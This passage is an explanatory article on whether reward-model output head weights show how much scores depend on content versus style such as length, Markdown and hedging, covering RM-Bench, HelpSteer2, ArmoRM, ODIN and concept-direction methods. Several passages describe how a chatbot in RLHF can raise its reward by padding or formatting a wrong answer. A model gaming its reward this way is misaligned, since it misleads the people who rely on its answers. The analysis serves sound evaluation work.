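# Can a model's output head weights show how much it relies on content and how much on style?

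## What an output head computes and what "reliance" means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Companies that train chatbots use it as a stand-in for human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make its later answers score higher. The score can rise because of qualities people want, such as correct reasoning, or because of presentation, such as length, headings, bold type and a confident tone. In most reward models the last step is a single linear layer, the output head, and researchers have tried to work out from its weights how much of the score comes from content and how much from presentation.

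Developers usually build a reward model from a language model and a collection of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge (a person, or another language model) preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the judge prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

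The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any probability.

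The score itself comes from the last hidden state. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector, which its layers revise one after another. In the standard recipe, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lays out, the reward model uses only its output at the final token, usually an end-of-sequence marker, and discards the outputs at all the others. Call the vector at that token $h$. The head multiplies it by a weight vector $w$ and adds a constant $b$, the bias:

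$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Compare two responses and the bias drops out:

$$r_1 - r_2 = (w \cdot h_1 + b) - (w \cdot h_2 + b) = w \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$$

So the head's contribution to a preference depends only on $w$ and the difference between two hidden states. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), another textbook, omits the bias from its reward equation, which doesn't change the preferences.

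The gradient of the loss shows how $w$ gets its values. For one pair, a step of gradient descent moves $w$ in the direction of $h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$, by an amount proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the judge's choice, so the pairs it gets wrong move $w$ most. The update does not depend on why the judge preferred the response. If chosen responses tend to be longer and $h$ encodes length, then $w$ will tend to pick up length along with whatever else separates chosen from rejected responses. The layers below train at the same time, which complicates this effect but does not remove it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier count in which the chosen response was longer 56 to 63% of the time across open preference datasets.

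The overall size of $w$ means little. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to get the ranking right. Doubling every weight doubles each gap between scores but doesn't change any ranking. A weight of 0.3 in one head therefore can't be compared directly with a weight of 0.6 in another.

### Content and style

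In everyday terms, content is what a text conveys and style is how it conveys it. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano and Velutharambath, 2021) states the premise behind automatic style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style. If content and style are separate, a program can change one without changing the other. This premise also gives a way to classify the features of a response. A feature is stylistic if some rewrite can change it without changing anything the response says, and contentful if changing it changes what the response says or does.

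Markdown, the asterisks and hash signs that display as bold type and headings, is about as purely stylistic as a feature can be. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write responses in Markdown and then remove the markup without paraphrasing. Their paper, *SteerRM*, defines format bias in terms of the difference in score between the two versions. The validity of a proof, on the other hand, is a feature of content, because rewording can't repair a false step.

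Research on style transfer often draws this line differently, treating whatever its datasets label as "style", including sentiment. The review *Text Style Transfer* (2020) questions whether sentiment is style. By the test above it is not, because changing "the food was good" to "the food was bad" changes the claim. A later overview, *Text Style Transfer* (2024), reports that some methods also assume each token carries either content or style, never both. This simplifies the algorithm but is implausible for a word like "probably", which can carry both.

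Length is the most awkward case, because a writer can always pad an answer without adding a claim but can't keep shortening it without eventually dropping one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by using grade-school maths problems, where padding is harmless. They had a language model lengthen correct solutions from about 171 words to about 477, then checked whether the padded solutions still beat wrong ones as often as the short solutions had. They allow length to matter, as long as length alone doesn't make a wrong answer win. An older reward model in their test favoured the padding, while several newer ones penalised it.

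Outside arithmetic, the extra words in a longer response often add content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both methods lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. On those prompts, length was probably a proxy for content that the annotators wanted.

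Hedging is even harder to classify as content or style. "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" make the same claim about the answer, but the second also makes a claim about the speaker's confidence. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model competent at the task should rank correct direct answers first, then correct hedged answers, then wrong hedged answers, and wrong direct answers last. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. A single weight on a pure "hedging" feature cannot do that, because it adds the same amount in both cases; the hidden state would have to contain a feature for hedging *combined with* correctness. None of the five reward models they tested came close to this ranking. All of them scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 22.6%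 on average when the correct answer was hedged.

The 2024 overview of style transfer counts paragraph organisation and cohesive devices as style. The test gives the same result, since an author can usually reorganise an explanation without changing any statement in it. But structure also helps readers follow a text, and a recipe is better with its steps in order. Sun and colleagues suspect that some reward models use formatting features partly to judge clarity. A reward model that gives some credit for style is therefore not necessarily wrong, but it is a problem if that credit outweighs the penalty for being false.

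### Three quantities that go by one name

"This model relies on formatting" can mean that formatting has a large weight in the output head. It can also mean that formatting accounts for much of the difference between scores on some dataset. This is its contribution, which is its weight multiplied by how much it varies in that dataset. Or it can mean that changing only the formatting would change the score.

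A toy reward model shows how much these can differ. Let $C$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $M$ be 1 for a response in Markdown and 0 for plain text. The hidden state has two coordinates. One, $m$, equals $M$. The other, $a$, tracks correctness imperfectly, because the layers below compute it as $a = C - 0.5M$, which is lower for Markdown responses. The head computes $r = 2a + m$. In the preference data, the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by 0.6 in $C$ and 0.8 in $M$ on average, so the average gaps are $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ in $a$ and 0.8 in $m$.

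| Sense of "reliance" | Correctness | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the head | 2 | 1 |
| Average contribution to the score gap | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Change in score when the feature alone changes | 2 | 0 |

Correctness has twice the weight of Markdown but half the contribution. Adding Markdown to a response does not change the score, because $m$ rises by 1, $a$ falls by 0.5, and $2 \times (-0.5) + 1 = 0$. The weight on Markdown cancels the leak of Markdown into $a$, a pattern that is common when a model's inputs are correlated. If the leak had the opposite sign, so that $a = C + 0.5M$, adding Markdown would raise the score by 2, twice what the weight suggests, even though the head is identical.

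Weights also depend on units. If Markdown symbols are counted in tens rather than ones, the weight must be ten times larger to give the same score, although the model's behaviour is unchanged. Contributions don't depend on units, but they depend on the dataset as much as on the model, and any errors in the features carry over to them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) splits the score gap between two responses into a sum of weights times feature differences, with a separate term for style, including verbosity. The style term should be zero when two responses share a style, but in practice it isn't, and the leftover noise makes the scoring less accurate.

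For most purposes, people care about the change in score. A chatbot in training can add bullet points to a wrong answer without making it any less wrong, so it matters whether the bullet points raise the score. From here on, "reliance" without a qualifier means this third quantity. The other two are easier to get, so people often use them instead.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of whether a reward model relies on style over content. The paper opens with three one-sentence answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scores the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer false but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raises its score to 4.66, the highest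 of the three.

The benchmark does this systematically for chat, code, maths and safety prompts. Each prompt has a correct response and an incorrect one (in the safety domain, one that handles the request properly and one that does not). Each response is written in three styles, which are concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Liu and colleagues pair every correct version with every incorrect version and sort the nine resulting comparisons into three splits. The correct response has the richer style in the Easy split, the styles match in Normal, and the incorrect response has the richer style in Hard. A model that scored only content would do equally well on all three splits. One that scored only style would get everything right on Easy and everything wrong on Hard, and would perform at chance on Normal.

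Sun and colleagues report baselines for six open reward models, all from the Llama 3.1 8B family, before any attempt to correct them:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8 | 73.4 | 47.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 |
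| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |

The six models' accuracy ranges from 83.9 to 91.9% on Easy and from 33.9 to 53.7% on Hard, where random guessing would get 50%. Their ranking on Hard is the exact reverse of their ranking on Easy. Accuracy on Normal barely varies, so the models are about equally good at telling right from wrong when style is not a factor, and they differ in how much style affects their scores.

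*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows that reward models trained on 26 million carefully filtered preference pairs can score higher than this. Its standard 8-billion-parameter Llama model reaches 86.5% on Hard, and an experimental version with extra data reaches 93.5%. Better data evidently removes much of the problem, though the smallest model in the series still scores only 54.8%.

RM-Bench's style axis also includes some differences in content. The concise versions are summaries. In the chat domain, the correct answer averages 40 tokens when concise and 351 when detailed, so a model that favours the detailed version may be scoring it higher for facts that the summary left out. The Markdown comparison probably varies content too. The instruction was to remove formatting and leave the content alone, but correct safety responses average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without, and formatting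 marks are unlikely to account for the whole difference. A low score on Hard is good evidence that something other than correctness is driving the reward, but weaker evidence of what it is.

### Why look at the head at all

Extending a benchmark like this takes a lot of work. Each new stylistic feature needs its own set of rewrites, someone has to check that they preserve the content, and the model has to score every one. Inspecting the head looks easier. In the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines, $w$ has only 4,096 entries, and the model uses them to compute every score. Nadaf's software library for inspecting reward models treats $w$ as "the natural axis" for any question about what they reward.

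For any direction $d$ in the space of hidden states, moving $h$ one unit along $d$ changes the score by exactly $w \cdot d$. Computing this takes 4,096 multiplications and a sum, with no need for prompts, responses, or running the model. If one direction represented correctness and another Markdown, two dot products would seem to show how much weight the head gives each.

The entries of $w$ come without labels, however. Nothing in the file of weights indicates which direction, if any, stands for correctness.

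## Heads whose inputs or outputs are named attributes

A reward model can avoid the problem of missing labels by outputting several named scores, such as "correctness" and "verbosity", instead of a single score. A final step can then combine them using weights that anyone can look up. Developers released several systems of this kind in 2024. Both the names and the weights are less informative than they look, even though these systems should be the easiest case for using weights to tell how much a model relies on each attribute.

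### The HelpSteer2 weights

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators rate about 21,000 chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained reward models whose output head has five weight vectors, one per attribute, all multiplying the same hidden state. The loss is the squared difference between each output and the annotators' rating. They combined the five outputs into a single score using a weighted sum with fixed weights. They searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response.

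| Attribute | 70B model, benchmark | 340B model, benchmark | 70B model, chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0 |

Verbosity has a negative weight in both benchmark columns. In the model card for *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, NVIDIA recommends the first column to anyone who wants a single score. It recommends the second for its 340-billion-parameter model.

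A long answer can still outscore a short one. NVIDIA's card defines verbosity as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, so a three-page answer to a request for a three-page essay should get a middling rating. The penalty is also just one term in a sum. The annotation guidelines contain rated examples that can be scored by hand with the 70B weights. One prompt asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 (in the table's order), and a full sentence with the same answer gets 3, 4, 4, 1, 2. The short answer wins, 7.60 to 6.70. Another prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. A list of 20 items, with the last one cut off mid-word, gets 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, and a single sentence blaming eczema on a tainted body and soul gets 1, 0, 3, 2, 1. The long answer wins, 6.75 to 2.70, because it loses 1.20 for its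 extra verbosity but gains 5.25 from the other attributes.

Verbosity has a correlation of +0.06 with helpfulness in the ratings, so there is little reason to expect a penalty. The weight may be negative because of the particular pairs in RewardBench. Or verbosity may be a suppressor, an input that gets its weight by cancelling an error in another input, such as a tendency for predicted helpfulness to rise with length.

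The other weights also need careful interpretation. Helpfulness counts for less than half as much in the 340B model as in the 70B model, although both trained on the same ratings. But annotators' helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so a search can move weight from one to the other with little effect on the ranking. The last column shows the "goodness score" that Wang, Dong and colleagues used when they trained chatbots against the 70B model. It leaves out complexity and verbosity, and they report that this combination best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. The same five outputs therefore have two sets of published weights, both justified by the same benchmark, and only one set penalises verbosity.

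These models do still have a single head vector. If $w_i$ is the weight vector for attribute $i$, $b_i$ its bias and $a_i$ its weight in the table, then

$$r = \sum_i a_i (w_i \cdot h + b_i) = \Big(\sum_i a_i w_i\Big) \cdot h + \text{constant}$$

The named attributes are a way of writing $w$ as a sum of five labelled pieces.

### ArmoRM

Fixed weights are awkward when prompts differ, because safety should count for a lot when someone asks for something dangerous and for very little when they ask for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ArmoRM, a reward model whose attribute weights depend on the prompt.

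The researchers started with an existing reward model based on Llama 3 8B, froze its layers, and used ordinary regression to fit 19 linear outputs on top, one for each attribute rated in eight datasets. The attributes include helpfulness, correctness and verbosity from the original HelpSteer dataset, truthfulness and honesty from UltraFeedback (which GPT-4 rated), a safety label, and several properties of code, such as readability. Some attributes are near duplicates, such as HelpSteer's "correctness" and UltraFeedback's "truthfulness", but the researchers kept both because different judges had rated them under different rubrics.

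A small neural network, the gate, takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that sum to 1. It trained on preference pairs while everything else stayed frozen. The ban on negative weights created a problem, because most of the 19 outputs correlated strongly with verbosity and the gate had no way to subtract it. So before applying the gate, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract some of the verbosity output $r_v$ from every other output:

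$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_v$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the Spearman correlation between $r_i'$ and $r_v$, which compares ranks, is zero on UltraFeedback. With Pearson correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be $\text{Cov}(r_i, r_v)/\text{Var}(r_v)$, the slope from regressing $r_i$ on $r_v$.

Putting the steps together, with $g_i(x)$ for the weight that the gate gives attribute $i$ on prompt $x$, the score is

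$$R = \Big[\sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big) w_v\Big] \cdot h$$

The vector in square brackets serves as the head vector, but it changes with the prompt, so the model as a whole has no single $w$. Two responses to the same prompt share this vector, so comparing them is as linear as in any other reward model. For code that requires a single $w$, Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 attribute vectors as a stand-in.

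The formula also shows that an attribute's actual weight can differ from the weight the gate gives it. Suppose that on some prompt the gate gives 0.6 to helpfulness and 0.4 to correctness, with $\lambda$ values of 0.5 and 0.3. The gate gives verbosity a weight of zero, but its actual weight is $-(0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3) = -0.42$.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The single-score model it was built from scored 83.6, and NVIDIA's 340B model, which is about forty times ArmoRM's size, scored 89.3. These results don't separate the effect of the gate from the effects of the verbosity correction and the additional training data.

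### ODIN

ArmoRM subtracts verbosity after the attribute outputs have finished training. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead tried to keep length out of the score during training, using only ordinary preference pairs and token counts.

Their reward model has two heads on one shared hidden state. The quality head $W_Q$ outputs $r^Q$, and the length head $W_L$ outputs $r^L$. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum $r^Q + r^L$, so the two heads together act as one ordinary head vector, $w = W_Q + W_L$. With this loss alone, the split between them would be arbitrary.

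A second loss pushes length into one of them. With $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation across a training batch and $L$ for the number of tokens in the response, it is

$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

This loss is lowest, at −1, when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's doesn't correlate with it at all. A third loss, $|W_Q \cdot W_L|$, penalises any overlap between the two weight vectors and reaches zero when they are orthogonal. Setting $W_Q$ to zero would trivially satisfy both penalties, so the researchers normalise the weights. After training, they discard the length head, and the chatbot learns from $r^Q$ alone.

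They tested this on Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot, with 22,065 preference examples from the OpenAssistant dataset. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, between reward and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.008 for the ODIN score, whose Pearson correlation with length was −0.03. Accuracy on held-out preferences fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. They then trained chatbots against both kinds of reward model and had GPT-4 compare the responses with Vicuna's. When responses averaged 210 tokens or more, the ODIN chatbots did better than chatbots trained on the ordinary reward whose responses were equally long, even when the latter also used tricks such as a length penalty. Eight college students who rated a smaller sample also preferred the ODIN chatbots.

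The correlation figures overstate how much length preference went away. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy separately for pairs where annotators chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one:

| Reward model | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality penalty | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

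Annotators chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that ODIN's quality head scores the longer response higher in about $0.66 \times 0.824 + 0.34 \times 0.546 = 73\%$ of pairs. The same calculation gives 78% for the ordinary model. A scorer with equal accuracy in both columns would score the longer response higher in at most 66% of pairs. So the quality head still clearly tends to score the longer response higher, even though its scores have a near-zero correlation with length.

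This is possible because the correlation pools responses to different prompts, whereas each preference compares responses to the same prompt. As Wang, Dong and colleagues point out, adding any function of the prompt to a Bradley-Terry reward leaves every preference unchanged. A model could therefore bring the pooled correlation to zero by lowering its scores on all prompts that tend to get long responses, and still favour the longer response to each prompt. It isn't clear from the published numbers whether ODIN did this, but its loss doesn't prevent it.

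### Orthogonal weights and correlated outputs

The orthogonality penalty has a more basic limitation. It is natural to think that two heads at right angles must measure unrelated things. But write $\mu$ for the mean hidden state and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of $h$. Then

$$\text{Cov}(W_Q \cdot h,\; W_L \cdot h) = \mathbb{E}\big[W_Q^\top (h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top W_L\big] = W_Q^\top\, \Sigma\, W_L$$

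$$W_Q^\top W_L = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; W_Q^\top \Sigma\, W_L = 0 \;\text{ for every such pair only if }\; \Sigma = \sigma^2 I$$

Orthogonality guarantees uncorrelated outputs only if the hidden states vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. A particular orthogonal pair can still have uncorrelated outputs without this condition, for instance if $W_L$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, but the penalty doesn't ensure this. For example, if $h$ has two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the heads $W_Q = (1, 0)$ and $W_L = (0, 1)$ are orthogonal, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.8. Heads that aren't orthogonal can also have uncorrelated outputs.

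ODIN's own comparison fits this. Kendall's $\tau$ was −0.04 with the length loss alone and 0.008 with the orthogonality penalty added, so the length loss, which measures correlation on actual responses, accounts for nearly all of the decorrelation. Chen and colleagues found that the orthogonality penalty led to better chatbots, so it may help in some other way, but a dot product of zero between two heads is not evidence that one of them is free of the other's feature.

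ODIN also doesn't deal with style in general. To decorrelate the quality score from length, its length loss needs a number for each response, and token counts are easy to get. Markdown symbols would also be easy to count, but a confident tone would need a separate measure. Removing length from the quality score may also remove content that correlates with length, as probably happened in the length experiments by Bu and colleagues.

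### Style inside the attribute scores

HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM both depend on the assumption that the output named "helpfulness" measures helpfulness. Wang, Xiong and colleagues motivate ArmoRM with the example of a reward that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer who can see these parts could change the mix to 100% helpfulness. But if the helpfulness output itself rises with length, the new score will still reward length, and no label will show this.

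Their remark about verbosity suggests this is a real possibility. A high correlation between two outputs doesn't prove it, because detailed responses may actually be more helpful. But the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is weak in the HelpSteer2 ratings (the 0.06 above), and only 0.26 even in the older HelpSteer data that ArmoRM used.

Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately enables a model to distinguish it from overall quality, but this can't be right for ArmoRM. Its lower layers are frozen, so training with squared-error loss amounts to fitting 19 separate regressions, only one of which involves the helpfulness weights. Those weights would be the same if verbosity had been left out. In the HelpSteer2 models the lower layers do train, so learning to predict verbosity could change the hidden state in a useful way, but no term in the loss penalises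 the helpfulness output for correlating with length.

Padding a response can raise its overall score despite the negative weight on verbosity, if the padding also modestly raises the helpfulness and correctness outputs. Suppose it raises the verbosity output by one point and the other two by 0.28 each, without improving the response. With the published 70B weights, the increases in helpfulness and correctness add $(0.65 + 0.80) \times 0.28 = 0.41$ to the score, and the increase in verbosity subtracts 0.40, so the score rises slightly.

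Researchers in image classification have studied the same problem for longer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from an image, such as "young", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone, so people can see what the decision rests on. The concept predictions often contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team name helps predict the class "male". High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage.

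*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. Task leakage occurs when the predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ carries more information about the label $Y$ than the true concept does, $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. Leakage between concepts can be measured similarly, by how much more information two predicted concepts share than their true values do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both for four designs, each trained once. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for leakage between concepts, and a probabilistic variant roughly doubled the first and tripled the second. One design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image without using its concepts, which means they can't explain its decisions.

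The second measure applies directly to reward models. If predicted helpfulness and predicted verbosity were much more strongly correlated than the 0.06 in the human ratings, that would suggest leakage. ArmoRM's gate is a fairly harmless bypass because it takes in only the prompt. It can change how much each attribute counts but can't pass along anything about the style of a response.

One known cause of leakage is that concept predictions are fractions. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to these "soft" labels, since the difference between 0.71 and 0.74 can encode something other than the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a crude remedy, which is to round every prediction to yes or no before the last step. NVIDIA's software for the 70B model includes a similar script that rounds each attribute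 to a whole number from 0 to 4. In the model card, NVIDIA advises users to turn the rounding off when they rank responses. This makes sense for accuracy, since whole numbers would produce many ties, but it means the fractions can still carry style.

### What later work kept

NVIDIA dropped the named attributes later in 2024. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, 93.0 against 92.4, and needed no weighted sum. They used it as the starting point for a Bradley-Terry model that scored 94.1 and became NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, which outputs one number. This final model has no readable scale. A 4 from the helpfulness-only model means "perfectly helpful", while the final model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5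 to 2.7 and can be interpreted only by comparison with scores for other responses to the same prompt.

The attributes remained in use for other purposes. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of ArmoRM's outputs, such as honesty and verbosity, to create training preferences, then grades the resulting chatbots on five of ArmoRM's outputs, three of which were not used in training. Any influence of style on those outputs would affect both the training and the grades. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the human ratings in HelpSteer2, rather than learned attribute scores, as targets for steering a model towards different preferences.

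Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that attribute models need expensive ratings and often can't attribute a reward to specific features. They instead take the head's inputs from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers work out what each feature stands for afterwards, so no one has to name the attributes in advance.

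## Projecting concepts and sparse features onto the head

Most reward models have no named attributes, only a hidden state $h$ and a head vector $w$. Measuring how much the head rewards correctness or Markdown first requires finding directions in the hidden state that represent them. One method starts with a concept and estimates its direction from example texts. The other takes directions from a sparse autoencoder and labels them afterwards.

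### Concept directions

Take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with a property and one without it. Run both through the model, subtract one hidden state from the other, average the differences over all the pairs, and scale the result to length 1:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} (h_p^{+} - h_p^{-}), \qquad v = \frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert}$$

The vector $v$ is the concept direction. Its cosine with the head vector, $\cos(v, w) = v \cdot w / \lVert w \rVert$, is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by $\lVert w \rVert$ removes the size of $w$, which has no effect on rankings.

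Nadaf did this for six concepts in Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and in ArmoRM:

| Concept | Skywork, cosine | Skywork, "causal slope" | ArmoRM, cosine | ArmoRM, "causal slope" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
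| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

In the Skywork column, confidence and hedging both have positive cosines of about the same size, even though the concepts are close to opposites. If the two directions were exact opposites, their cosines would have opposite signs. Perhaps the positive examples for all six concepts share something else that the model rewards, such as being more fully worded, and this shared part accounts for much of each cosine. So the cosines may not show that Skywork's model rewards verbosity slightly more than helpfulness, or that ArmoRM rewards none of these concepts much.

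There is also a simple reason why this method can't reveal much. Multiply the average difference by $w$:

$$w \cdot \bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p (w \cdot h_p^{+} - w \cdot h_p^{-}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p (r_p^{+} - r_p^{-})$$

The right-hand side is the average difference in score between the positive and negative examples. So if $h$ is the exact input to the head, the cosine has the same sign as that average, and scoring the example texts is enough to determine it. This holds only approximately for the table, because the library takes $h$ just before a final normalisation step. Anything else that differs between the positive and negative examples affects the cosine exactly as it affects the scores.

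Other texts can easily give a different answer. Nadaf's library also includes a few pairs of responses meant to differ in only one property. Skywork's model scored the longer versions lower (three pairs) and the more confident versions lower (two pairs), although verbosity and confidence both have positive cosines. It also strongly penalised sycophancy (two pairs), although its highest cosine is with agreement. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That is possible, but it wouldn't explain the results for verbosity and confidence, and two or three pairs per property are too few to be conclusive.

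### What the slope adds

To compute the "causal slope", the library adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state at the last token for six values of $\alpha$ from −2 to 2, records how the score changes, and fits a line. For Skywork, the slope is almost proportional to the cosine, so it isn't an independent check on it. Dividing each slope by its cosine gives 2.95, 2.82, 2.92, 2.87, 2.93 and 2.90.

The appendix explains why. By default the library adds the vector at the final layer, where only the normalisation step and the head remain. Normalisation divides the hidden state by a number $s$ that depends on its overall size. If the added vector is short compared with $h$, then $s$ hardly changes, and

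$$r(h + \alpha v) - r(h) \approx \frac{\alpha\, w \cdot v}{s} = \alpha\, \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{s} \cos(v, w)$$

The factor $\lVert w \rVert / s$ is the same for every concept, so the slope on Skywork must be roughly a constant times the cosine and adds no further evidence. The formula leaves out the learned gain that the normalisation step applies to each coordinate, and this omission may account for the small differences.

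Nadaf also reports that the response to $\alpha$ is a straight line, and takes this as strong evidence that the model represents the concept linearly. But a random vector added at the same point would also give a nearly straight line, because almost everything after that point is linear. Adding the vector at an earlier layer would be a better test, since the later layers could then respond to it.

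ArmoRM's slopes contain information beyond the cosines. The ratio of slope to cosine ranges from 0.05 for agreement to 0.10 for confidence. The cosines use the average of ArmoRM's 19 attribute vectors, and the twofold range shows that this average poorly approximates a head vector that changes with the prompt.

ArmoRM's slopes are about a hundredth of Skywork's, mostly because the two models score on different scales. On helpfulness pairs, the typical score gap is 6.4 for Skywork's model and 0.08 for ArmoRM. The helpfulness slope is 13% of this gap for Skywork's model and 10% for ArmoRM. The same calculation for verbosity gives 18% and −6%, so the models may really differ on verbosity. The cosine of 0.08 is small but well above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size.

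### Splitting a score into sparse features

A concept direction answers only the question that someone thought to ask. If a reward model gives credit for ending with an offer of further help, six cosines for other concepts won't reveal it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might. Its encoder turns $h$ into thousands of feature activations $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ by adding up one learned direction $d_i$ for each active feature:

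$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + e$$

Here $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector and $e$ is the error, whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Multiplying by $w$ splits the difference in score between two responses into one term per feature:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \sum_i \big(f_i^{(1)} - f_i^{(2)}\big)(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (e^{(1)} - e^{(2)})$$

Feature $i$ has weight $w \cdot d_i$, and its contribution is that weight times the difference in its activation. This works only if the SAE was trained on the head's own input. At an earlier layer, $w \cdot d_i$ leaves out what later layers do with the feature. The weight also depends on the length of $d_i$, so Nadaf's library rescales every $d_i$ to length 1 during training.

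The error term $e$ can matter even when it is small. Training an SAE minimises the squared length of $e$, which treats all directions alike, but the head uses only the direction of $w$. An SAE could therefore reconstruct 4,095 of 4,096 dimensions perfectly, with excellent reconstruction figures, and miss the one that determines the score. Applying the head to the reconstructed hidden states would show how closely the scores match the originals.

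Nadaf lists this decomposition as an experiment still to run. It would test whether a few features have most of the weight and whether the top few explain most of the variation in scores on new data. Training the SAE for one layer takes 8 to 24 hours on an A100 GPU.

### SARM, a head that acts on sparse features

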